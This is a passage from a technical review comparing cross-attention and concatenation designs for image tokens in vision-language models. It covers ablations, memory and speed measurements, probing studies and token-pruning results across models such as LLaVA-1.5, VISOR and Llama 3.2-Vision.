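| Fixed image tokens | Image tokens pass through the feed-forward steps of the language model | Average rises from 54.7 to 56.0 |
| No earlier images | Text attends to all video frames instead of only the latest | 1.0 to 4.3 points higher on video benchmarks |

Joint attention barely changed the average. It lets words that need nothing from the picture attend to text instead of only to image tokens, but the model apparently learned to work without that option.

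Small losses from sharing matrices and replacing layers are unsurprising, because these changes make the model smaller or faster. Replacing only every fourth self-attention layer, which leaves half as many layers that read the image, lowered the average a little further, to 65.3, compared with 69.8 for concatenation. Alayrac and colleagues had seen a similarly small decline when they used fewer cross-attention layers in Flamingo.

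For single images, updating the image tokens is the only change in the table that raised the average score. Scores rose 2.4 points on high-resolution charts and documents and 2.5 on reading text in images, but fell 0.9 on general questions. This test was smaller than the others and kept the vision encoder frozen, which explains the lower starting score. A frozen encoder cannot learn to compensate when the image tokens are not updated, so updating them might help less in full training.

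The test also covers only half of what happens to image tokens under concatenation, because image tokens in the modified model still could not attend to one another. The paper does not test attention among image tokens separately, so its ablations cannot show whether this attention accounts for the remaining gap on charts.

### Memory and speed

The team measured the resource use of the Helium models on a single GPU. They tested streaming by simulating live video, with the model writing five text tokens per frame.

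| Measurement | Cross-attention | Cross-attention with feed-forward updates | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed (text tokens per second) | 1,817 | 1,504 | 1,501 |
| Training memory | 32.9 | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| Streaming speed (frames per second) | 6.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Streaming memory | 6.1 | 6.1 | 29.5 |

The paper gives no unit for memory, but only gigabytes are plausible for a single GPU. Concatenation needs nearly twice the training memory and almost five times the streaming memory, and processes fewer than a fifth as many frames per second.

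The middle column shows that sending image tokens through the feed-forward steps accounts for 25 of the 30 extra units of memory in training, because the training program must store intermediate results for every image token in every layer. In streaming, sending them through these steps adds almost no overhead. Concatenation is slow there because old frames stay in the sequence, so each new word has more and more tokens to attend to.

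Developers often compress the image to reduce the computation that concatenation requires. Böhle and colleagues used a small module to compress 1,156 image tokens into 128, which lowered the average score from 69.8 to 63.8 and the score on charts and documents from 74.2 to 62.7. Cross-attention with all the tokens lowered the average by 1.7 points, so keeping every token without updating it reduced the average much less than updating a few summary tokens.

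### LLaVA with fixed image tokens

Other groups began with concatenation models and removed the updates to the image tokens. In *ViCA*, Liu, Wu and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with the original data and two-stage recipe. They first kept the image tokens fixed after the projector but let text attend to them in every layer. Then they also limited that attention to the few layers their earlier diagnosis had picked out. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks, relative to the original model.

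| Model | Fixed image tokens, all layers read | Fixed image tokens, few layers read | Reading layers in the last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-3B | 100.3% | 98.7% | 9 of 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.8% | 97.8% | 8 of 32 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 97.4% | 97.0% | 8 of 40 |

The loss is small in all three sizes, but the 3B average understates it. The 3B model improved from 28.6 to 34.9 on the Chinese version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test on which the original was weak, and this one result raised its average. Without that test, the 3B model keeps 97.6% of the original's performance with all layers reading and 96.5% with nine (calculated from the published scores).

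The final 7B version needs about 4% of the original computation on image tokens and processes a prompt 3.5 times as fast. The effect on accuracy differs widely between tasks. Its score on yes/no questions about objects was essentially unchanged (86.7 against 86.8), but its TextVQA score fell from 58.2 to 55.5. On eight benchmarks that depend more on visual detail, it kept 94.3% of the original model's performance. Some of these benchmarks are weak tests of whether fine detail was lost, because the original model, LLaVA-1.5, could barely do them. For example, it scored only 20.4 on InfographicVQA.

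The clear failure is locating objects. On three benchmarks that ask for a box around a described object, the 7B version kept only 74.8% of the original score. On one RefCOCO test set, the share of boxes that overlapped well enough with the correct one fell from 63.1% to 40.9%, while the share with a correctly placed centre fell less, from 92.0% to 81.5%. So the model usually still finds the object but places the edges of the box badly.

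Liu, Wu and colleagues did not report these location tests for the version in which every layer attends to the image, so the loss could come from the fixed image tokens, the layers that don't attend to the image, or both.

In *Layer-wise Vision Injection with Disentangled Attention for Efficient LVLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the image tokens fixed across layers but let the text attend to them in every layer. Their method, LVIDA, gives each layer separate key and value matrices for the image. Text tokens attend to image and text in one softmax, as in LLaVA, but only the text passes through the feed-forward step. With 728 image tokens and 64 text tokens, this cut the language model's computation by 90% for models of up to 3 billion parameters and by 88% for Vicuna-7B.

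Zhang, Li and colleagues justified this by measuring how far each token's vector moves from its starting point. In ordinary concatenation models, the image tokens stayed very similar to their original vectors in every layer, while the text tokens changed a lot, so the researchers concluded that updating image tokens is redundant. High similarity is weak evidence for that, because a small change in direction can carry the one fact the answer needs. Their better evidence is that the modified models performed comparably to the originals, but their nine benchmarks don't test charts or dense documents, where cross-attention did worst in the Helium comparison.

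### Charts and documents

Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues (2026), in *VISion On Request*, directly tested VISOR, a modified LLaVA-OneVision with half a billion parameters, on those tasks. Most of its layers process only text. A few add a cross-attention step, in which text tokens attend to the image tokens without changing them. A few others remain ordinary self-attention layers over the whole sequence, which also update the image tokens.

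The team sorted the benchmarks by removing all image tokens from random sets of layers in the original model and recording how much each score fell. They called ChartQA, DocVQA, InfographicVQA and OCRBench "hard" because their scores dropped sharply, and called nine others, including GQA, POPE and TextVQA, "easy". They then trained a separate model for each combination of layers.

| Cross-attention layers | Layers that update the image tokens | Easy benchmarks | Hard benchmarks |
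|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 63.3 | 51.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 63.4 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 63.9 | 58.3 |

Adding layers that update the image tokens improved results on the hard tasks, but adding more cross-attention layers did not. Adding seven layers that update the image tokens raised the hard-task average by 6.3 points and the easy-task average by only 0.5. These layers also let text attend to the image in 15 layers instead of 8, but that is unlikely to explain the gain, since going from 6 to 10 layers where text attends to the image added just 0.3 points.

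Another possible explanation is that the self-attention layers extract information from the image better because they use LLaVA-OneVision's original weights, which had far more training than the new cross-attention layers. Keeping those layers but preventing them from updating the image tokens would separate this effect from the effect of better image tokens.

The unmodified model scored 61.5 on the easy benchmarks and 57.1 on the hard ones, below the best version of VISOR. The extra training seems to have helped VISOR, since its final version also improved by eight points on ScienceQA, where updates should matter little. It is therefore fairer to compare the rows of the table with one another than with the original model.

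Bulat and colleagues also compared the original model's image tokens between layers, using a score that is 1 when two layers arrange the tokens in the same way. The score stayed above 0.9 on ScienceQA and fell to about 0.6 on DocVQA. They take this to mean that the model refines its image tokens to solve hard tasks. However, image tokens that precede the question cannot depend on it, so the larger change on DocVQA must come from its images, which are scanned pages.

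Because the missing refinement doesn't depend on the question, a cross-attention model could make up for its fixed tokens by using a better vision encoder to do the refinement in advance. Meta added eight layers to the encoder of Llama 3.2-Vision. Böhle and colleagues fine-tuned the last layers of their encoder, which may be why their DocVQA gap was only 1.4 points.

### Image tokens that correct one another

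The evidence for updates so far consists of benchmark scores. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) looked at what the updates do to the image tokens. They trained models on the LLaVA-1.5 recipe with Vicuna-7B and three different vision encoders. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to predict from each image token what its patch shows (wall, floor, sky and so on), and compared the resulting map with human labels. They scored the map by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the area they cover together, then averages over classes.

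Scores dropped when the projector converted the encoder's output for the language model, then rose again through the language layers. With CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens inside the language model ended up scoring higher than the encoder's output, so language layers trained mainly on text can improve a map of an image.

To test whether the image tokens do this by attending to one another, the team chose pictures in which the model confused two classes, e.g. ceiling patches labelled as sky. They blocked all image tokens from attending to the patches labelled "sky" in every layer, and the wrong labels disappeared sooner than in the normal model. When they instead blocked attention to the patches labelled "ceiling", more errors remained in the middle and late layers. Correctly labelled patches thus seem to help neighbouring patches get the right label.

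This is direct evidence that image tokens exchange information, which does not happen in Llama 3.2-Vision's language model. However, the knockout part uses selected pictures with a known confusion. The results are also a classifier's labels rather than the model's answers, and the model may answer without using information that a classifier can find.

The first image token normally cannot attend to any of the others. Wu and colleagues also trained models in which image tokens could attend in both directions, and accuracy at that first patch rose by 14 percentage points. With the SigLIP encoder, the best map score rose from 35.4 to 41.3. Question answering hardly changed for the CLIP model (62.6 and 62.7 on GQA, 46.9 and 47.0 on TextVQA). The SigLIP model gained 3.4 points on TextVQA but lost 4.9 on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users. These large improvements in the image tokens therefore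 did not consistently lead to better answers.

Updates seem to matter for tasks that require relating many small parts of a picture precisely. Liu, Wu and colleagues saw the largest loss on drawing boxes, Bulat and colleagues on charts and documents, and Böhle and colleagues gained most from updates on charts, documents and text. In all three studies, models could still name objects and answer general questions without updates. Layer-skipping results from Palacios and colleagues suggest the same for at least one model, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, which performed worse when its image tokens skipped a stage of processing, even though the text did not need to read them at that stage.

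The evidence is better for charts than for boxes, because only VISOR varied the number of updating layers while keeping the cross-attention layers fixed. The obvious test for boxes is to give the 7B version of ViCA a few updating layers and see whether the edges improve.

### Dropping image tokens in Llama 3.2-Vision

A cross-attention model that leaves its image tokens unchanged may also need fewer of them. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* tested this on Llama 3.2-Vision with Trimmed Llama, a method that uses each head's attention scores to choose which image tokens to keep and discards the rest during inference.

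The saving comes from the cache, where a model stores keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. A four-tile image has 6,400 tokens, and eight cross-attention layers each store keys and values for all of them, which makes 51,200 entries. The 32 self-attention layers store that many only when the text reaches 1,600 tokens. If every entry takes the same space, the image therefore fills most of the cache when the question is short.

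The selection works because the cross-attention layers mostly attend to the same tokens. According to a summary of *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* on Nota AI's blog, the method selects most of the image tokens in the early layers, and the selection changes little in later layers. The method reduced cache size and response time without lowering performance.

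Concatenation models can also do without many image tokens. In the comparison by Liu, Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 99.4% of its average score when the pruning method PyramidDrop cut the computation on image tokens by more than half. With only 32 of the 576 tokens left, the model kept between 58.6% and 94.7% of its score, depending on the pruning method. In both designs, then, a fair share of the image is redundant for common benchmarks.

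However, when Bulat and colleagues applied five pruning methods to LLaVA-OneVision, cutting computation by a factor of four to six, the models lost 2 to 5 points on the easy benchmarks and 8 to 24 on the hard ones. An average over many benchmarks can hide such losses, so Trimmed Llama's result would be more informative broken down by task, with charts and documents reported separately.

Pruning should also work differently in Llama, for two reasons. First, removing an image token after an early layer of LLaVA ends its influence on both the text and the other image tokens, while in Llama it ends only its influence on the text. Second, *VisiPruner* found that attention in the middle layers of concatenation models shifts to regions relevant to the question, so early pruning can discard a patch that matters later. Early pruning is safer in Llama because its attention is stable.

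VISOR offers a rough check because it updates its image tokens in only a few layers. Removing about three quarters of those tokens with a pruning method called VisPruner lowered VISOR's hard average from 58.4 to 55.9, while the same method lowered LLaVA-OneVision's from 57.1 to 35.1. Bulat and colleagues used a somewhat stronger setting on LLaVA-OneVision, and the two models were trained differently, so the comparison only suggests that models that update image tokens in few layers tolerate pruning better.

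### Equal scores from different mechanisms

Most of the results above are benchmark scores, and models with similar scores may work differently. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept only 71.2% of its average score when Liu, Wu and colleagues switched off the feed-forward updates of its image tokens without retraining, but 99.2% when they retrained it without those updates.

| Updates removed from LLaVA-1.5-7B | Without retraining | After retraining |
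|---|---|---|
| Attention among image tokens | 91.7% | 100.2% |
| Feed-forward steps on image tokens | 71.2% | 99.2% |

Some of the loss without retraining may come from disruption. Even so, the two models can't reach their answers by the same steps, because one of them has no such updates.

The retrained model must do the missing work elsewhere, but it has few places to do it because LLaVA's recipe keeps the vision encoder frozen and the projector handles each patch separately. If the model still needs to combine information from several patches after the encoder, it has to do so at the text positions. Researchers looking for a fact such as "yellow shirt" in the image tokens would probably find it in the middle layers of the original model but not in those of the retrained model, although both would answer "Yellow".

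The Helium pair's similar scores show that a cross-attention model can be nearly as capable as a concatenation model. They don't show whether image information reaches the word tokens at the same depth in both models, or reaches the last token by the same route. The pair would be well suited to testing this because both models use the same language model, encoder and data. The cross-attention layers also sit beside the self-attention layers in the same blocks, so attention knockout would avoid the wide gaps between cross-attention layers that make the Llama 3.2-Vision results less precise. Nobody seems to have run this test yet.

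The converted Qwen model could help explain the late fusion that *FG-TRACER* found in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because it has Qwen's original language layers but fixed image tokens. If image information reached its text tokens earlier than in the unconverted 3B model, the exchange among image tokens would be a good explanation for the delay. If the information still reached them only in the middle layers, the language layers themselves would be the more likely cause.
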